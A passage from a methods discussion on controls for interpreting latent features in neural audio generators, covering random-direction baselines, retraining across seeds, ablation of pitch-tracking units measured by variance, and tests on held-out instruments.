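| Untrained network | Training produced the link between the latent and the feature | None of the generator studies discussed here |
| Retraining with new seeds | The training procedure and data produce the link reliably | One retrained sperm-whale generator |
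| Ablation | The model needs this part to produce or vary the feature | Network bending, mostly without matched random units |
| Held-out sounds | The link extends beyond the sounds used to find it | Common for probes, less common for interventions |

A direction's effect can be compared with the effects of 99 random directions, which are easy to generate. If the direction is no different from a random one, it has a 1 in 100 chance of having the largest effect. Even when all the directions have the same norm, this test can be too easy to pass. Only 16 of the 128 coordinates in the RAVE strings model carried much information, so a random direction of unit length over all 128 would have about an eighth of its squared norm in those 16, and its length there would be only about 0.35. The random directions should therefore be limited to the informative coordinates.

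An untrained generator usually produces noise, which has no clear pitch, so it is a useful control for level or brightness but not for F0.

After retraining, the researcher should look for the feature's direction again instead of checking the same coordinate. If every run has a direction for pitch but it is a different mixture of coordinates each time, the result fits the rotation argument. If each run has a single coordinate for pitch, something in the training favours that axis. If only some runs have a pitch direction, the original finding may have been an accident of the seed. Beguš and colleagues changed both the seed and the code size when they retrained the whale generator, so the effects of the two cannot be separated there.

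Every pitched sound has some pitch, so an ablation of McCallum and Grierson's pitch-tracking units should measure how much the pitch still varies:

N = 1 − V_after / V_before,

where V is the variance of pitch across many latents, in squared semitones. If replacing the chosen units with their averages gives N = 0.9, and doing the same to matched random units gives 0.05, the chosen units are responsible for most of the variation. The outputs need to keep a clear pitch, because a tracker's errors on damaged sound could raise or lower V_after.

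Held-out sounds should come from different recordings and ideally from different instruments. If a direction found with flutes and oboes also raises the pitch of a cello by the predicted amount, it is much less likely to reflect a quirk of the original recordings.
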